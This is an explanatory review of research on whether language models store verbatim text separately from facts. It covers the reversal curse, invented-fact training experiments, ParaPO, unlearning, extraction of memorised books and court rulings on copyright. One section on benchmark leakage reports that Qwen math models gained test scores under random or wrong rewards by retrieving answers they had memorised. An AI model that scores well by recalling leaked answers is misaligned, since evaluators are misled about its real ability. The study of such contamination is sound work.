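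In the first layer, 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise stayed below 30%. So the separation isn't just a product of K-FAC's errors. In the last layer, however, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, and no number of directions separated them. Results from three layers of OLMo-2 may therefore not hold for the whole model.

The result also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. The sharp directions favoured the true task when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images only, but when they included the wrongly labelled ones, the separation became weaker in some layers and broke down for the network as a whole. Since a direction is flat only relative to a particular sample, the directions for chief executives would presumably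 have looked sharper if Merullo and colleagues had measured curvature on 20 million tokens of business news, and more of those facts might have survived.

Bernstein and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why flat directions can contain more than memorised noise. In a simple linear model with n training examples, r useful features and d features of pure noise, a useful feature blends into the noise if its variance is below:

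1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would fall below it, so deleting the flat directions would remove some of that feature along with the noise. The same could happen to a rarely mentioned fact. This supports the fragility reading, though the study tested neither facts nor recited text.

Memorised material can also interfere with a general rule. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on number problems until it had memorised the training tasks and become worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharp directions in its second MLP layer improved its performance on new tasks, but doing the same to attention made it worse at both new and training tasks. Merullo and colleagues saw a similar benefit in an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. After the edit, it gave the true label for 66.5%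 of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%. The classifier could still work out the true label from the image, but a language model that loses the name of a chief executive has no general rule for recovering it. The same kind of edit can therefore improve an image classifier and still remove useful knowledge from a language model.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model uses different parameters for the same fact in different tasks, so a fact may not have a single set of weights to compare with the weights used to recite a passage. The damage that Merullo and colleagues measured with quiz questions may therefore not extend to other tasks that use the same facts.

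A method from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, could provide a more direct test. It estimates which part of a weight matrix W serves a chosen set of inputs and not a reference set:

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ summarise the activations for the chosen and reference inputs, and † marks a generalised inverse. In the simplest case, if activations along one direction have strength 9 for the chosen inputs and 1 for the reference inputs, the method assigns 90% of the weight in that direction to the chosen inputs. Subtracting W⁺ from an image classifier removed one category, such as cats, while largely preserving the others. Researchers could apply the method with recited passages as the chosen inputs and factual prompts as the reference, then swap the two sets. If each subtraction impaired only the ability it targeted, on tests of equal length, recitation and factual recall would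 depend on at least partly different weights.

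## Can a model recite a sentence without being able to use the fact in it?

Most of the experiments so far used finished models, whose training data states any well-known fact in many wordings. To test whether a model can store a sentence without being able to use its content, researchers need to control the wording. They usually invent the facts, so the model can learn them only from the sentences in the experiment.

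### Biographies that a model could complete but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. The sentences gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested them on the other half.

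Given a biography up to the point where a fact appears, the models predicted the first token of that fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. They could answer nearly all the questions about the first half, so they had learned the question format. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the biographies made little difference.

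Variety in the training text made a large difference. Five versions of each biography with different wording but the same sentence order raised accuracy to 41%. Five versions with the same sentences in different orders raised it to 70%, and varying both wording and order raised it to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's final-layer vectors at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each person's biography, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled versions, the classifier could identify almost every fact before the biography had stated any of them.

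In a fixed-order biography, the birth date, birth city and university together identify a person as well as the name does. A model can therefore predict the employer from those facts without ever linking it to the name, which is all a question provides. Shuffling the sentences makes the name the only reliable cue. The results for birth dates fit this explanation. The birth date always came right after the name in the unshuffled biographies, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

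This result also qualifies the account of factual recall in which early layers gather information about a subject at the last token of its name. Whether a model does this for a fact apparently depends on how the training text presented the fact. A model can complete "She had a professional role at" by relying on the rest of the passage, much as it would when reciting. However, the classifier used only the final layer, so it could have missed information stored in another form in the name's vector.

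### Facts that work in one direction

Rewording a fact isn't enough if its parts always come in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions:

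| Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a model had been trained on text that put the name before the description, prompting it with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. This failure to learn "B is A" automatically from "A is B" is called the reversal curse. Models can work out the reverse if "A is B" is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving the fact from the weights.

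GPT-3 could answer questions it had never seen as long as they ran in the trained direction, so the reversal curse isn't a case of recitation without recall. The model had learned to name the composer when given the work, but not the work when given the composer. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities it was asked about, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because GPT-4's training data is secret.

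Training can reduce the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy was 0% when they never hid the name that the model later had to produce, so the model needed practice in predicting that name.

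Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the model now stored one fact usable in both directions. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In left-to-right models, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether the step between two vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though their test would miss a nonlinear link. If they are right, a model that can answer in more than one way may have learned the fact separately for each.

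### Learning a request form before the fact

In their experiment with invented capitals, Jang and colleagues wanted to separate weak learning of a fact from the lack of a way to retrieve it. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages:

1. In request-form training, both copies learned the same 1,000 made-up capitals. The statement-only copy saw them as "The capital of A is B." The five-form copy saw them as statements, key-value entries ("Capital of A: B."), questions, dialogues and instructions.
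2. In target-fact training, both copies received identical text containing 1,000 new capitals, always as statements. Each fact appeared about eleven times.

Any difference in how the copies retrieve the new capitals must therefore come from the first stage. The researchers tested 300 of those capitals using eight forms of request and averaged the results over eight runs. Only one of these exact forms, the statement, had appeared in either stage.

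| Request | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The scores on the trained statement rule out weak learning as the reason for the 0.0% score on the list entry ("- Capital of X:"). Making the second stage four times as long didn't raise that score.

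The first stage didn't have to teach true facts. When Jang and colleagues assigned each country another country's capital in that stage, the model later scored 63.9% on list entries for the new capitals. When the first stage covered currencies instead, the model scored 90.0%. The model had carried over a way of retrieving facts rather than information about particular countries.

The 97.7% overstates that ability, because the list entry is one of the trained forms with a dash in front. The five-form copy scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is" and 22.7% on "X capital:", the two requests that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any trained form. It had learned to answer after a few more endings but had not learned to find a capital however the request was worded.

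The statement-only copy also relied on how the request ended. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across sixteen requests, average accuracy was 2% when the request shared one final token with the training sentence and 97% when it shared four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request had little effect. Meaning had some effect, though less than a familiar ending. "The seat of government of X is" still produced the correct capital for 35.9% of countries.

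### The state just before the answer

Because the ending mattered so much, Jang and colleagues examined the residual stream at the request's last token, which they call the context state. When they gave the statement-only copy the list entry and replaced its context state at layer 4 with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the trained statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random vector of the same size did not restore any accuracy, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

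The inserted state could have carried the answer, so the researchers also took states from requests about other countries. The model still gave the right capital for the country in the prompt 95.1% of the time. It must therefore have obtained the capital from the rest of the prompt and its own weights, and the inserted state seems to have enabled retrieval without supplying the fact. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that information about the relation reaches the last position first.

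A state from "The currency of X is" worked nearly as well, at 94.6%. That may be partly because these invented countries had no currencies in the training text, so the model had no competing fact to retrieve.

Much of the effect came from a single direction. The researchers subtracted the average context state for "The value of X:" from the one for "The value of X is", which left a difference unrelated to capitals. Adding this direction raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 92.1%. A direction calculated from capitals also worked for birth years, with 96.9% accuracy, almost the same as one calculated from birth years.

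This direction can't account for every failure. "X's capital is" also ends in "is", but it worked only 3.9% of the time. The effect varies between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list entries without any request-form training, probably because its earlier training included many lists. Removing the direction from the restoring vector reduced accuracy to 1.0% in Pythia but left it at 94.4% in Qwen.

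Jang and colleagues also changed the context state while the model was learning. The training sentences stayed the same, but at layer 4 the researchers pushed the state toward those produced by other request forms. They then tested the model normally on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the push:

| Model | No change | Random push | Targeted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
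| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

The model therefore learns a fact together with the internal state that precedes the answer. If later requests produce a very different state, the model can have the fact in its weights but recall it only when prompted with something close to the original sentence. In Qwen, a random push was enough to make the facts considerably easier to recall, perhaps because the model learned them under a wider range of states.

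Later training can also make such facts accessible. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented pairs joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After the model had memorised 100 author pairs, they trained it for eight epochs on just one of them with an ordinary prompt. It could then retrieve all the others through that prompt, and it answered differently worded prompts correctly about 75% of the time.

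Fine-tuning on half of the people hardly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Wu and colleagues likely got a different result partly because their pairs put the answer right after the name, so their model had already linked the two. Their model had also already learned ordinary language, while the biography models were trained from scratch.

### Can a model learn the facts without the text?

The reverse case would be a model that can use the facts in a document but can't recite it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for this with FictionalQA. To build it, they had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, corporate documents and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text.

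To test recitation, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prompted the models to produce the last 50 tokens of a document. With enough repetition, the models could do this for documents they had trained on, but almost never for unseen ones. For the main experiments, the researchers stopped training after about 500 steps, which was fewer than five passes through the documents and well before the strongest models had memorised every ending. The models may still have memorised some endings by then, so these experiments don't test learning without any recitation.

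They tested the facts with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the source document. The models never trained on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved, but it improved almost as much on events it had never read about:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

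The extra gain on trained events was about half a percentage point, or roughly nine of the 1,984 questions, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than learning the specific facts. Some wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often ranked it first before training. The model may largely have learned what an answer in this fictional world looks like. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that it learned mainly from general patterns in the documents and that they can't separate facts from style.

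FictionalQA better supports the opposite case, in which a model can recite text without being able to use the facts in it. Models trained on the fact sheets soon reached near-zero error on them, which suggests that they had memorised most of the text, yet they improved less on the questions than models trained on the news articles and other varied documents. Repetition may also have contributed to this difference, because training included only about 66 fact sheets and the models saw each one more often. When the researchers raised the share of fiction in the training mixture to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorise the documents without any period of wider learning.

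A training method called goldfish loss provides some further evidence that a model can learn facts from text it can't recite. It excludes some tokens from the training objective, so the model isn't directly trained to predict them. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that had seen book passages 128 times reproduced most of them almost exactly, scoring above 0.95 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap. Models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 but did about as well on general benchmarks. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) also found that models trained this way showed comparable knowledge on most benchmarks. These benchmarks don't test knowledge of the passages that the models failed to recite, so the lack of recitation and the retained knowledge may concern different texts.

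In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, each written in ten paraphrases. Most of the models learned to answer questions about those facts in forms that never appeared in training. This shows that varied sentences can teach usable facts, but the study didn't test whether the models could recite those sentences.

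The models could also confirm a fact before they could produce it. For example, a model might confirm that Hoibalbali cures an invented disease before it could name the cure. A model may therefore answer multiple-choice questions like those in FictionalQA correctly before it can state the facts without seeing the options.

### Why the two cases need not mean two stores

If a cleaner experiment showed that a model could use a fact without being able to recite the sentence containing it, the two cases together would form a double dissociation in behaviour. But because the dissociation would come from training models differently, rather than from damaging different parts of one model, it would show only that recitation and factual recall require different training, not that they use different weights.

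A single store of associations could produce both cases. Suppose a person's employer always follows the same five sentences of their biography in the training data. If the model stores the employer under a cue made from those sentences, it will complete the biography but fail on a question that gives only the name.

Suppose the person's biography has six sentences, each of which appears in five equally common wordings that vary independently. The facts are the same every time, so the model can learn a strong link between each fact and the name. But even a perfect model of this text would reproduce any particular version of the biography with a probability of only (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. It would therefore know the facts but rarely recite a given version, without needing separate stores for facts and text.

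Jang and colleagues' replacement experiments support this explanation for at least one failure. After they replaced the context state, the model retrieved a capital that was already in its weights, so the original request failed because the model couldn't access the stored fact. The reversal experiments are evidence against this explanation because they suggest that the model stores separate entries, but two entries could still be in the same layers and use the same mechanism.

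Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier results suggest that the two models retrieve a person's employer differently. In one model, the classifier could identify the employer only after the surrounding sentences, while in the other it could do so from the name. To test whether these two kinds of retrieval also depend on different components, researchers could train one model on fixed biographies of some people and varied biographies of others, then ablate components and compare the effects on recall for each group. Keeping the groups distinct could be difficult, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also made facts about the others much easier to extract.

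### Do large models have the same problem?

Most of these models are small, and apart from the celebrity test, the facts are artificial. A model trained on billions of web pages has been trained on real facts in many wordings and on almost every form of request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 13 models of various sizes on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original article up to that point, followed by either an unfinished sentence or a question. It counted a fact as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

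GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model counted as having encoded a fact after one success but as knowing it only after four. The articles, which averaged about 116 words, could also have contained clues to the answers.

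Unlike the small Pythia models, larger models had little trouble with changes in wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the article's text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The direction of the question still mattered, as GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. But in multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce.

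## What does the distinction change for removing text, testing knowledge and copyright?

A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel may not mind if it can still name the author. Whether a developer can remove the text and keep the knowledge depends on how much recitation and factual recall overlap. In weight-editing experiments on OLMo-2 7B, the model lost many facts with the curvature edit but few with BalancedSubnet. Further training is another option, and it doesn't require finding where the model stores the text.

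### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to favour a reworded version of a passage over the original. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 segments whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. A larger Llama model then rewrote each segment in different words with the same meaning. For an original x and its paraphrase y, the training signal was:

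loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β · log[π(x) / π₀(x)])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. Both versions contain the same facts, so the loss does not directly train the model to forget them.

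The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A passage counts as recited if the longest series of tokens shared with the true continuation, in the same order, covers more than half of it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For quotations, the researchers asked for named poems and the openings of named books, all in the public domain.

| Version of the model | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | MMLU | Requested quotations produced |
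|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 26.5% |
| ParaPO on random segments | 24.4% | 12.6% | 63.7% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO on memorised segments | 21.6% | 1.6% | 61.2% | 1.5% |

ParaPO training cut recitation of books by 90%, although it included none of the test passages. The model had learned to recite less in general. It lost 2.8 points on MMLU, or about 7% of its score above the 25% that guessing would give, but it lost nearly all the quotations that a user might want. This result fits Chen and colleagues' view that wanted and unwanted recitation come from the same underlying memory.

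MMLU is a weak check on whether the model retained the facts, because its questions are not specifically about the 16,000 segments. A better test would compare the model's answers to questions about those segments before and after training.

To restore the model's ability to quote, the researchers added a line to each training example, either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". The model learned to prefer the original text after the first and the paraphrase after the second. They applied this to Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and mixed in ordinary preference data to protect its other abilities. With copying allowed, the model produced 27.5% of the quotations, compared with 28.0% before this training. With copying forbidden, it produced 10.5% of them, and its recitation of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%.

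If one line in the prompt can bring the quotations back, they must still be in the weights. ParaPO therefore changes when a model recites, which may be enough for a developer who wants original poems but would not satisfy someone who wants the text deleted.

### Unlearning a particular text

Unlearning methods train a model to forget a specified text. Chen and colleagues tried two on the collection that supplied their book passages. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the text, while negative preference optimization treats the text as a rejected answer without supplying a preferred one. They cut recitation of the books to 0.4% and 0.0%, and MMLU scores hardly changed. Recitation of web passages fell only to about 28%, and the overlap between the model's creative writing and existing web text stayed about the same. But recitation of quotations on request fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, so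 unlearning one set of books somewhat reduced recitation of others.

An unchanged MMLU score doesn't show whether the model can still recall what happens in the books. MUSE, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, separately tests whether a model can continue passages from the text it is supposed to forget and whether it can answer questions about the text's content. Most of the methods they tested reduced both abilities to some extent, but often made the model less useful in general.

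MUSE counts lost knowledge of the forgotten text as a success. A method that erased a novel's wording but preserved every fact about it would pass the test for verbatim memorization and fail the test for knowledge, even though a developer worried about copyright might want exactly that result. How unlearning should be scored therefore depends on whether the objection is to the wording or to the information.

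### When the exam was in the training data

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on the web, and so in training data. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that this had happened with Qwen2.5-Math models. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by rewarding it for correct final answers, but earlier researchers had found that these models also improved on standard tests when the rewards were random, or even when they went to wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach mathematics. Yan and colleagues suspected that the training instead made the models more likely to retrieve answers they had already seen.

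In one check, the researchers cut questions short and tested whether a model could complete them and then answer correctly. Success suggests memory, because a partial question doesn't give enough information to work out the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B showed signs of memory on MATH-500, an older benchmark, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B did not. The researchers found no comparable improvement in completing truncated questions on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks.

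Perplexity was a second sign. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers, whose perplexity fell, but worse at predicting the full text, whose perplexity rose. For Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

To find where this happens, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the retrained Qwen into the original. Copying MLP activations restored more of the accuracy gain than copying attention activations. The effect stayed high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that turning certain MLP neurons up or down strengthens or suppresses the model's use of leaked answers.

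The neuron experiment is better evidence of a cause than the layer map. In the layer map, the effect is high from the early layers onwards, so layers 18 to 20 stand out only as the last place where copying still works. The sample is also imperfect, because the researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before retraining and right afterwards. The model also improved on some LiveMathBench questions, perhaps because it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

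### What a reworded question can show

Asking several versions of a question gives more information than asking it once. Suppose the original question is "Pens cost €2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" The table shows what three hypothetical models would do: one that can only recite the original text, one that has flexibly linked the problem to its answer, and one that does the arithmetic.

| Version of the question | Correct answer | Recites the text | Remembers the answer | Works it out |
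|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | €8 | €8 | €8 | €8 |
| "A dozen pens, sold in threes at €2 a set, come to what price?" | €8 | Fails | €8 | €8 |
| Original wording, but with 15 pens | €10 | Probably €8 | Probably €8 | €10 |
| "Pens cost €2 for" (question cut short) | None | Completes the question, then €8 | May complete it | Can't know what is missing |

Rewording a maths question exposes a model that relies on the question's exact wording, but not one that remembers the answer. A remembered answer can survive paraphrase, just as a remembered capital city does. To tell whether a model remembers the answer or calculates it, the tester has to change a number in the question. A real model may do some of both, for example by recalling the method and calculating the result.

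A factual quiz is meant to test what a model remembers, so it's fine if the model saw the answers in training. The concern is that the model may be able to give an answer only in response to one familiar string. Rewording the question tests for this, but a failure is ambiguous, because the model may have the fact in its weights and lack a way to retrieve it, as happened with the invented capitals. A fair quiz would therefore ask for each fact in several ways and report the spread of results as well as the average.

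### How much of a book can come out?

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts. A model that recites three pages of a biography therefore raises a copyright question, but one that only states the subject's birthplace does not, so lawyers need to know how much text a model can reproduce.

How much of a copyrighted book a model has memorised depends heavily on the book and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of copyrighted books from open weight language models* (2025) tested 17 models and recovered substantial parts of at least some books. A revised version, covering 200 books and 14 models, found that most models had not memorised most books, even in part, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few entirely, including Harry Potter.

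Counting near-verbatim text raises such estimates. In Cooper and colleagues' *Great Gatsby* example, the exact sentence, the version with the ellipsis and a third close variant have a combined probability of 0.358. A user would therefore get one of the three in more than a third of attempts, but only one attempt in seven would count under an exact-match rule.

Near matches are harder to measure than exact matches. A researcher can calculate the probability of one exact continuation by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the continuation's token probabilities. Near matches have far too many possible versions to check. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a form of beam search, which builds several probable continuations at once, and discard those that differ too much from the original. They report significantly more extraction risk than exact matching reveals.

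### When does a model contain a copy?

If a chatbot prints a chapter of a novel, the printed chapter is a copy. It's less clear whether the model itself was a copy of the chapter before anyone prompted it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is already a copy of that work under copyright law.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a court applying current US law would be more practical, finding a copy of a particular work in a model only if that work is straightforward to extract in the outputs. They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier piece, and the two don't flatly contradict each other, since the later one is largely a forecast of what judges will do. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the later piece discusses, though he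 had no clients as of July 2026.

The two approaches would treat *The Da Vinci Code* differently. A court that asked what the weights contain would look at a figure closer to the 68.5% of the book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. A court that asked what a user can easily get would look at the 12.3% that was almost certain to come out within 100,000 attempts, or at a smaller share, since making that many attempts is hardly straightforward. The approaches would also give different results for a model trained with ParaPO. If the training made recitation rare, the model might fall outside the practical test, but the text would remain in the weights, and Cooper and Grimmelmann would still call the model a copy.

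Lemley himself has doubts about the word "contains". In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he wondered whether a model holds a copy of a book or just instructions for making one on request. Researchers have a similar dispute over whether models store passages or rebuild them from general knowledge of language. Interpretability research is unlikely to settle the legal question, because a model that rebuilds a chapter perfectly every time is as useful to a pirate as one that stores it. The question matters greatly to developers because a court can order the destruction of infringing copies.

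### What courts have said so far

European courts have disagreed. As Lemley and Cooper recount, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. A UK court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

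The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, reports in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court counted memorisation inside the model as reproduction in its own right. The court reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can get them back out, and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. Claims Journal adds in *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) that Suno must disclose the revenue it made from the infringement.

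Comparing a model to a JPEG works best for heavily memorised songs. A JPEG shows the same picture every time someone opens it, but a model may produce a memorised passage in one attempt out of two or one out of 500. US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy, though Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU's highest court that a special right for press publishers covers only an article's form of expression, since publishers should have no monopoly on the news (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). A Hungarian publisher had sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. The case concerns this right rather than copyright itself, and articles that the chatbot fetched from the web rather than text in its weights.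 In Szpunar's view, an answer may infringe if it reuses an article's form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got around a paywall to reach the article. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that on Szpunar's view a paraphrase isn't automatically safe. An answer could have almost no verbatim overlap with an article and still follow its presentation closely enough to infringe, so a low score on an extraction test doesn't show that the answer is lawful. Training a model to paraphrase everything it remembers would reduce recitation, but its developer couldn't assume that this solved the legal problem.

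### Where wording and fact can't be separated

A rule based on wording doesn't protect the information in personal data. Suppose a model has memorised "Ann's number is 555-0142". ParaPO would train the model to prefer a paraphrase such as "You can reach Ann on 555-0142", which would leave Ann no better off because it still reveals her number. Copyright doesn't protect the number either, since it is a fact. A test for whether the model reveals it would have to ask for the number in many ways, including by giving the number and asking whose it is.

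Fiction also blurs the distinction between factual recall and regurgitation, because the author invented the "facts" a model recalls, such as who killed whom in a novel. In 1998 a US appeals court found that a quiz book about the sitcom *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, and it treated the "facts" in the quiz as the invention of the show's writers. A model that answers enough questions about a novel could therefore raise a copyright problem even if it never recites a sentence from it.

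A model can also learn some facts that it can state only by reciting the text that contains them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed biography per person, and these models could complete a biography but rarely answer new questions about the person. Stopping such a model from reciting would remove almost the only way it can state the person's employer. This is most likely to happen with obscure facts that appear in a single document, which are also the facts that general exams such as MMLU are least likely to test.
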